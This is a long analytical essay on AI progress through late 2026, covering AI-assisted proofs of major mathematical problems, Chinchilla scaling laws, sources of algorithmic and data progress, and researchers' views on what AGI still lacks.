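On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, but this estimate is very rough because a family can contain several results or several proofs of one result, and OpenAI itself decided which results were significant enough to publish.

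OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people steered this work much less than they steered the Navier–Stokes project. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

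The quality of the checking varied too. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, says OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification. Engadget says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group hasn't endorsed them. The release is best treated as a large set of claims, many with Lean proofs.

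Later that month, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem. The model had apparently proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to understand fully.

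This proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write Clay's statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On that view, the model did something very difficult using an approach that a person had already worked out.

### A proof nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for any large number *x* is always less than

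√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

which is about 550 for one million. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a function now called the zeta function, apart from the exempt ones, lie on a single line. The positions of those zeros determine how large the error can get.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The company didn't expect the same techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros lie on the line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

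On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude over about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line." HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese summary of his note, says that Claude had important ideas for combining existing methods.

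The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certifies both the statement and the proof. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for the library. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. There is little reason left to doubt the result, although Clay still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because it waits at least two years after publication before recognising a solution.

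Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Nobody can yet explain why. Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand the parts Claude worked out, and that the code is "full of garbage" he should have removed. He expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary.

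De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI's result isn't a proof, because a proof has to give people insight. That seems too strict, since mathematicians can now rely on the hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis. But they do identify what the result lacks by Deutsch's standard, which is that it shows the hypothesis is true without yet showing why, like the computer proof that four colours are enough for any map. That could change quickly, since Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft guide to the proof's methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

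### Where there is no Lean

Results in other sciences are harder to check. One of the clearest comes from theoretical physics, where researchers can still check much of the work mathematically. In February 2026, a group of physicists, including some at OpenAI, reported a formula for how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, interact in a case that physicists had usually assumed was impossible. They had calculated the answer by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were very complicated. GPT-5.2 simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the physicists tested it with standard methods. Here, too, people chose the problem and worked out the examples from which the model generalised.

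In biology, it is harder to tell how much of a discovery was the AI's, and no proof checker can settle the question. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen says that it had already been studying the system.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a study that avoided this problem by giving AI agents research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. The weakness was presumably in the agents' scientific judgment, such as deciding which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant. Two papers are very little evidence, but the result is similar to what Si and colleagues found when people carried out AI-generated research ideas. Models do much worse when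 they have no automatic way to check whether they have gone wrong.

### Remixing or searching?

The mathematical results show that language models can do more than repeat or blend known answers. There was no known answer to the Riemann hypothesis to repeat, and a blend of failed attempts would not have passed the checkers. This refutes some critics' claim that language models only remix what people have written, if that is what they mean by remixing.

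If remixing means joining known ideas in new ways, the critics have a better case:

| Result | Who chose the problem | What it built on | Status in late November 2026 | Boden's kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A group that isn't sofic** | OpenAI staff | Papers from 2016 and 2019 | Lean proof, credit disputed | Combinational |
| **Navier–Stokes, with a force** | OpenAI staff | An approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Lean proof, credit disputed | Exploratory |
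| **Yang–Mills existence** | OpenAI staff | Balaban's methods | Lean proof, written version unpublished | Exploratory |
| **Riemann hypothesis** | Alpöge | Existing methods, as far as anyone can tell | Certified but not understood | Combinational, provisionally |
| **Gluon formula** | Physicists | Cases worked out by hand | Proved and checked by its authors | Exploratory |

But combining known ideas is a kind of creativity, and people make great discoveries that way, as Darwin did after reading Malthus. It would be odd to call this creative when Darwin does it and remixing when a machine does. The critics' claim is only interesting if it means that models can't come up with a new concept that changes a field. None of these results clearly disproves that. The Riemann proof could contain such a concept, but nobody understands it well enough to tell.

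The other reading is that the models are very good at searching for answers to questions people give them. The number theorist Frank Calegari borrows the image of a library that contains every possible book, and says that Alpöge found the volume with the proof and took it off the shelf. This makes the search sound too easy, because a blind search of that library could never have reached a proof 17 million lines long. Whatever method Claude used, it must have been very good at choosing where to look, which is a large part of what people mean by having ideas.

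The search reading is right that people chose every problem. That is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems, because the companies mostly asked their systems to solve famous problems rather than find new ones. A better test would be a problem for which people have not already found a promising approach. The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem, called the mass gap, may be one. Witten thinks the models have nothing like Balaban's work to build on there, and guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish," that a solution is "pretty far off."

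## The case for scaling

In 2020, GPT-3 usually got two-digit multiplication wrong. Six years later, language models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Over that period, developers added enormous amounts of computation and data, so the simplest plan for building AGI is to add more of both.

People who say that scaling works may mean that more computation, data or parameters will keep improving models, or they may mean that known methods, scaled up far enough, will reach AGI. The first, weaker claim could stay true for decades even if the second is false, because a model can keep getting better at most things without ever learning to do others. Almost everything researchers have measured concerns the weaker claim.

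### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods that relied on more computation repeatedly beat methods that relied on human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years programming in what people understood about the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and much more computation.

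Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers work as if the amount they have were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge makes the program less suited to methods that improve with more computation. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can grow without limit.

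This implies nobody needs a theory of creativity. Sutton says the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so developers should build in only the methods that can find such complexity. A theory of creativity would be another account of "how we think we think", and a program built on it would probably be outperformed by more general methods, as the chess experts' rules were.

Deutsch has a good reply, though. Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can", so he wants to build in methods of discovery rather than existing discoveries, and a theory of how minds create explanations would describe such a method. The Bitter Lesson is therefore a stronger argument against programming in knowledge than against looking for a better way to learn. Sutton's examples also all come from tasks with a clear score, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly, and nobody has a score like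 that for explanations.

Language models may not be an example of the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Patel that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to run out of data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. His 2019 essay recommends search and learning in general and never mentions language models, though R&D World describes his criticism of them as a public reversal.

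Patel suggested that a language model could at least be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge, but in practice they get locked into it. AlphaGo gives each of them some support. It learned from human games first and still beat Lee Sedol, but a later version that learned only by playing itself easily beat the earlier one.

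### What ten times the computation buys

The weak claim has a formula behind it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that this equation described the results well:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss is the average pretraining penalty per token, −ln *p*. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the error from having too little text. A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

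The constants Hoffmann's team published were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, because they didn't have the original data. Their constants fit these results much better than the published ones. One of the original researchers later explained that the team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the errors worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

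Hoffmann's team had also built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, and the best policy is to increase both about equally. With ten times the computation, each therefore grows by √10, or about 3.16, which gives 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

before: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

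after: 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211

In terms of probability, this means the model typically gives the right token a 14.6% chance instead of 13.9%. Ten times the computation has cut the part of the loss above the floor by a third. The gain in probability looks small partly because even a model of unlimited scale would reach only about 16%.

By the same formula, each halving of the part above the floor multiplies the computation needed by nearly 50. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which would give the first halving in just under three years. Most of that growth comes from spending more money. If spending stopped growing and hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year, the weak claim would still be true, but the same halving would take almost ten years.

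Data is the other constraint. A thousandfold increase in computation calls for about 32 times as much text, and people don't write that much more in a few years. If the text stayed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.075, and no model, however large, could get the loss below 1.892. Developers can reuse text or have models write more of it, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much this helps at the largest scale.

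All of this assumes that the formula holds beyond the models it was fitted to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed its practical recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. But in tests reported in *Skaling* (2026), the formula's errors mostly grew outside the range of the data. In one set, errors far outside that range were about three times as large as those within it.

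### What the average leaves out

The formula predicts the loss but not a model's abilities, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are routine. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and the probability a model gives it rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.00045, less than a hundredth of the reduction from using ten times the computation.

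Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 95% of the time will finish the task without a mistake 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time.

The formula is compatible with both sides' arguments because it contains no information about abilities. A proponent of the strong claim can argue that the hardest abilities come with the last small reductions in loss, so it would be foolish to dismiss them. A critic can argue that if the decisive step contributes so little to the loss, pretraining does very little to teach it.

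Another way to test the weak claim is to compare computation with benchmark scores directly. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, did this with eight Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so it had little time to change its methods between them. The post extended their trend to GPT-4.5, assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times the pretraining computation of GPT-4, and found that it matched or exceeded the trend. That is only one model, but it suggests that pretraining was still working as expected in 2025.

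### More practice and longer answers

OpenAI nevertheless changed course with GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and by that pattern GPT-5's pretraining would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled up the training that comes after pretraining.

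Much of that later training is reinforcement learning. Developers can scale it by giving the model more problems, more attempts at each problem, or more room to reason in each attempt. This method yields little information for the compute it uses. Pretraining gives the model a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, an attempt may run to thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, and if the model passes only 1% of the time, it carries an average of 0.08 bits.

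Pretraining still matters partly because a better pretrained model succeeds more often when it starts practising, so it learns more from each attempt. OpenAI's Brockman made much the same point in an interview quoted by R&D World.

The early gains from scaling reinforcement learning were also unusually cheap. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, developers can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total cost by 9%. Once it takes half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, predicts that progress will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027.

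Developers can also scale the computation a model uses while it is answering. They pay for training once, however many people use the model, but longer answers cost more every time. Models can do much less when they can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well they do under this restriction. Models such as GPT-5.5 got about half of the questions right when the questions took people roughly three minutes. The length of question that models could get right half the time had doubled about once a year since 2019, much more slowly than the length of the tasks they can do when allowed to reason and use tools.

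The main objection to this kind of scaling is that it seems to teach models one skill at a time. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that companies exist to build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this work would be pointless if developers were close to a machine that learned as people do, since a new employee doesn't need a custom-built course for every program in the office.

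Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a version of this worry, that training would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that data shortages will slow rapid progress but not stop it. That is a forecast, whereas Patel described what companies were already paying for. But Patel's argument is about how close the companies were to human-like learning in 2025, and it doesn't show that practising many skills can never produce a general one.

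### The record to late 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. It can compare models that have no benchmark in common because other models have been tested on both old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones. On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The headlines that declared scaling dead when GPT-5 came out were wrong if "dead" meant that progress would stop.

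Genewein and colleagues consider this kind of index a sound basis for extrapolating. But its units are arbitrary, and nobody knows what an AGI would score. The index also measures the effect of everything developers changed, so a rising score isn't evidence that scale alone caused the increase.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a more intuitive unit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time human experts take to complete tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In the table published with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 reduced the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a horizon of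 at least 16 hours.

The estimate is a lower bound ("at least") because METR has few tasks long enough for the agent to fail often, and it needs such tasks to find a horizon. It calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The January update also covered only 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates, partly because some old models were no longer available.

The horizons show that agents got much better at long programming tasks within about a year, which supports the weak claim if scale was the cause. But a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that an agent can replace someone for two working days, because the tasks are all software tasks and an agent that succeeds half the time is far from reliable.

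### How much came from scale and how much from ideas

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two for the years 2012 to 2023. They collected 231 language models with known size, training data and scores on standard texts. They fitted a version of the scaling law with an extra factor for better methods, which let each year's models behave as if they had more parameters and data than they did.

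By this measure, the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods were worth as much as 22,000 times the computation, while the computation developers actually used grew about a million times. That is 4.3 tenfold increases from methods and 6 from computation, so computation contributed about 58% of the total. In a second calculation, based on the improvement in scores between pairs of models, scale accounted for 60–95%.

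Ho and colleagues warned that they had inferred the 22,000-fold saving rather than observed it. They assumed that a better method saves the same share of computation at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption by training models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

They first took a small transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying the individual savings together suggested that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older one, but the savings overlapped, and it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

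The rest of the 22,000 seemed to be missing, so they looked at whether the savings grew with scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extended to about 10^22 arithmetic operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the trend gives these figures:

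| Change | Times less computation needed | Share of the total, counted in tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|
| **From LSTMs to early transformers** | 352 | 72% |
| **A better balance of parameters and text** | 3.7 | 16% |
| **Everything else they counted** | 2.6 | 12% |

The total is about 3,360, much closer to Ho's estimate. The second row is the advice from Hoffmann's team, which replaced an earlier rule that put too much of a growing compute budget into parameters. The first two savings grow with computation and together make up 88% of the total.

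The calculation's weak point is how far it extends the trend. Its 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times bigger than the largest LSTM runs in the experiment, so a small error in the slope would change the answer a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test changes in data. Still, they give good reasons to doubt Genewein and colleagues' view that many small inventions steadily add up.

A few old ideas became more valuable because developers spent more on computation, which supports the case for scale, but the biggest item in the table is itself an idea, the transformer. A developer who had relied on LSTMs and more computation from 2016 onward would have needed 352 times as much computation to match a typical notable model of 2023. With training computation growing fourfold a year, that is a delay of about four years. It might have been longer in practice, because an LSTM has to process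 text in order, which makes it hard to share the work among thousands of chips. The transformer was very useful, but the numbers don't show that it was a conceptual breakthrough, meaning one that no amount of scale could replace.

The result also makes good ideas harder to find. A method that looks unimpressive in a small test may be the best one at large scale, so researchers need a lot of computation to discover it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. If computation stopped growing, new ideas might become scarcer.

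*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a different explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because everyone was moving toward larger scale. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found methods that work well with little computation, though nobody can rerun the last decade to check.

### The part played by better text

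Better data may be a third source of progress, besides computation and algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of typical public training recipes and typical public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest budget, six years of improvement in text helped as much as 12 times the computation, while six years of improvement in recipes helped as much as 3.7 times.

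The improvement in text came mostly from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. The 2019 collection held pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, while the 2025 collection was filtered with a program trained to predict which text would help a model most. This work is closer to careful engineering than to either scale or new ideas about intelligence.

Patel and Han think their result understates the value of the recipes, whose main contribution was to stop very large training runs from breaking down. They also suspect that large models depend less on clean text than small ones do. Filtering also has a limit, because it only selects from existing text.

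The data explanation does help account for progress that scale can't easily explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and suggests that better data is the likeliest reason. Its author's best guess is that better methods and data together cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about ten each year, but he would not be surprised by any factor from two to 50. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300. With estimates this uncertain, nobody can say with much confidence what share of recent progress came from scale.

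### From a trend to AGI

Brockman came close to the strong claim in 2026, when he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years. R&D World contrasted this with the views of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. Marcus says that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip, and that Moore's law stopped holding. He cited the disappointing performance of Llama 4 and GPT-5. That evidence is much weaker now because models have improved so much since, but he is right that a trend can stop without warning.

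Even if the trend continues, it may not lead to AGI. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16 hours that METR can measure. At tenfold a year, agents would reach year-long tasks in a little over two years, but they might still be unable to do everything a person can do in a year.

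That conclusion follows only if long tasks differ from short ones mainly in length. This may well be true for a lot of programming, because a big project breaks down into smaller ones and tests show whether each part works. It is much less obvious for Darwin's work on species. He couldn't have divided it into 2,000 separate hours beforehand, because for the first year or more he didn't know what theory he was working towards.

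A defender of the strong claim can answer that people said similar things about mathematics, and that models now find long proofs without being given a step-by-step plan. This is the best reason to take the claim seriously. But a proof checker can reject any invalid proof, and the mathematicians had already chosen the statement to prove. Supporting the premise for work like Darwin's would require timing agents on long projects where they must also choose the question, and METR's software tasks don't include that.

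## The case that ideas are missing

Researchers who think scale isn't enough usually complain that machines learn slowly, which is a more basic problem than an inability to choose questions. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He expects a hundredfold increase in scale to make models different, but not to transform everything, so he talks of a return to the "age of research".

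Others say AI lacks different things, such as lasting memory or a grasp of cause and effect. Most of these gaps have a proposed remedy, and several remedies already work on a small scale.

### Learning from few examples

Sutskever compares two students who are both good at competitive programming, one who practised for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique, and one who practised for 100. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. This could explain why a model that excels in contests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when told about the second.

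Driving is a popular example of the same gap. A journalist at Transformer had to practise for 50 hours before taking her driving test, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. If she averaged 30 miles an hour, she drove about 1,500 miles, and the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Waymo's total isn't the minimum its cars needed to learn, and because a teenager learning to drive has already had years of practice at seeing, with eyes and a brain that evolved for it.

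Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain much of people's skill at seeing and moving. But people also learn algebra and programming from few examples, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. The argument is good but not conclusive, because abilities that evolved for language or navigation may also help with algebra.

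Language models can also learn quickly in one sense. Since GPT-3, models shown a few examples of a new task in a prompt have often gotten the next case right. Pretraining may do for a model some of what evolution and childhood do for a person. But the model does not keep the new skill once the prompt is gone, and the skill is least reliable on tasks unlike anything in its training.

Sutskever discusses one remedy, a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who blunders away a queen doesn't have to wait for the end of the game to know something went wrong. If a value function indicated after 1,000 steps that an approach was hopeless, a model could learn at once not to start that way, instead of waiting for a single score at the end. AlphaGo had a value function, and temporal-difference learning is a way to train one.

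But Sutskever says that anything a value function makes possible is also possible without one, only more slowly. So a value function would save computation without supplying the principle he thinks is missing. He has views about that principle but says he can't discuss them, so outsiders can assess only his claim that it is missing. He also admits that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case part of the gap is due to a lack of scale.

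### Learning that lasts

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on continual learning. He told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that nobody had solved it as of January 2026. A model with frozen weights, whatever its size, can look something up but won't retain it a week later.

Training the model further, the obvious solution, tends to make it forget what it knew. Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 2)² on French and (*w* − 5)² on German. Training on French sets *w* to 2. Training on German then moves it to 5, and the error on French rises from 0 to 9.

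In 2017 a DeepMind team that included Hassabis proposed a partial remedy called elastic weight consolidation:

total error = error on new task + λ × Σ importanceᵢ × (new weightᵢ − old weightᵢ)²

The importance of a weight is how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. If both are 1 in the example, the best value of *w* is 3.5, and the error is 2.25 on each language. That is a poor compromise, but a real network has a huge number of weights, and the ones that hardly matter for French can change freely. With this method, one network learned ten Atari games one after another, though not as well as ten separate networks did.

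Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. Resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values kept the networks learning. These results show that continual learning is possible, but they don't show that either method would work in a model the size of Astra.

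Another approach, which takes less computation, is to include the model's past in its prompt. According to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a Chinese summary of his recent interviews, Hassabis regards very long prompts as a stopgap, because a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video. He would prefer something closer to the brain, which replays experiences during sleep and keeps what matters. Long prompts also require a lot of computation. Dubach explains in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

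Better software around the model can still achieve a lot. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves, even though its weights were the same. This is evidence that some memory problems need only good engineering. But written notes help most with knowledge that can be put into words, and people can't learn a skill like riding a bicycle just by reading their own notes.

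Sutskever thinks the usual definitions of AGI hide this problem. By those definitions, he says, a human being isn't an AGI, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and has to learn on the job. He would aim for something like a very bright 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks machines need a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but a video has far too many possible next frames to list. If a network has to make a single prediction of the pixels, its best prediction is an average of the possible frames. For a pen balanced on its tip, which could fall left or right, that average shows a faint pen on each side.

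LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of what happens instead of the picture. Training on video works like this:

1. Hide part of a video.
2. Use a network called an encoder to turn the visible part into lists of numbers.
3. Use a second encoder to do the same for the hidden part.
4. Have a third network, the predictor, guess the hidden part's numbers from the visible part's numbers and the position of the gap.
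5. Adjust the first encoder and the predictor to bring the guess closer to the target.

error = distance between predicted numbers and hidden part's numbers

The numbers don't have to record every leaf on a tree behind a moving car, so the system can leave out details that nobody could predict. This should make it less vulnerable to the noisy television. But it could also learn to leave out everything. If both encoders turned every video into a row of zeros, the predictor would always be right, but the zeros would contain no information about the videos. Meta's version guards against this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. Training never adjusts the copy directly.

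In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how a robot arm's movements change the camera image. Given a picture of the goal, the robot predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, makes the first movement of the most promising one, and repeats the process with a new camera image. Meta reported that the robot succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up objects it had never seen and put them somewhere else.

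This is good evidence that the method works for short physical tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes such models will also handle abstract causes and effects, which could help with plans such as entering a new market, but moving a cup isn't much evidence for that. V-JEPA 2 also needed a great deal of video, so LeCun's alternative still requires scale.

Hassabis agrees that AGI will need world models, but he does not think language models are a dead end. He told Kantrowitz that large pretrained models will certainly be a key part of an AGI, and that the only question is whether they will be all of it. He sees DeepMind's video generator, Veo, as an early world model, because making liquids and objects move realistically takes some grasp of how they behave. Training both kinds of model on the same data and giving them the same planning tasks would be a fairer test than comparing Veo's videos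 with Meta's robots.

### Learning by doing

Sutton proposes starting from experience instead of human text. His ideal agent acts, sees what happens, receives a reward and adjusts itself, with no separate training phase. More text wouldn't replace this experience, because text written by other people doesn't contain the results of the model's own actions.

AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, is the strongest example of this approach. But it played about 44 million games, far more than any person could, so learning from experience doesn't by itself solve Sutskever's problem. AlphaZero also had a perfect simulator, where its mistakes did no harm. An AI learning to treat patients would have neither that much practice nor such a simulator, and Hassabis says it is unclear whether methods that worked in games will carry over to the messy real world.

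World models may help here by letting an agent practise in situations it simulates. Danijar Hafner and colleagues built DreamerV3, an agent that learns this way. It learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task with many steps, without seeing people play. Minecraft is more varied than chess, but researchers can still run it as often as they like.

### Programs and symbols

François Chollet proposes searching for a new program for each new problem. He thinks ordinary training gives networks skills that work on problems similar to their training examples, but an unfamiliar puzzle may need a short procedure that nobody has written before. A language with 100 basic operations allows 10 billion five-step programs. If a network can narrow each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 programs remain, and a computer can try them all.

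In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied a version of this to Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles, which show a few examples of a rule and ask for the next result. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per puzzle and chose among those that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles, many more than the model had solved by answering directly. The result was impressive for a model that wasn't designed for the task, though every puzzle came with examples against which the programs could be checked.

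Gary Marcus wants to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. In the 1990s he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When it was later given 1111, it output 1110. The part of the network responsible for the last digit had only learned to produce 0, and more even numbers wouldn't have helped. The rule "output whatever you are given" would have worked for any number.

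That kind of network does fail in this way, but modern designs can avoid the failure without adding symbols. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can learn to copy a digit at one position and then do the same at every other.

The case for joining neural networks and symbolic programs is stronger when a problem needs certainty. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and a symbolic program works out everything that follows. If that doesn't prove the result, the model suggests another. In 2024 it solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. Marcus can also count this year's Lean proofs in his favour, because Lean is a symbolic system. A supporter of scaling can reply that the models learned to write Lean much as they learned to write English. Either way, the idea of combining the two isn't missing,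 since developers already use it.

### What Deutsch thinks is missing

These are all engineering gaps in the sense that researchers can describe what success would look like, such as a model that learns to drive in 50 hours or still remembers in June what someone taught it in March. David Deutsch, by contrast, wrote in his Aeon essay that AGI needs "nothing less than a breakthrough in philosophy", a theory of how brains create explanatory knowledge.

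A machine could solve every engineering problem and still not meet Deutsch's standard. JEPA learns to predict, but Babylonian astronomers could also predict without explaining what they saw. Sutton's agent pursues a reward, which Deutsch thinks is the wrong basis for a mind. Chollet's program search comes closest, because a short program that fits a few examples can look like an explanation, but someone has to supply the language in which the programs are written. A physicist who explains gravity by the bending of space is adding a basic operation that the language didn't have.

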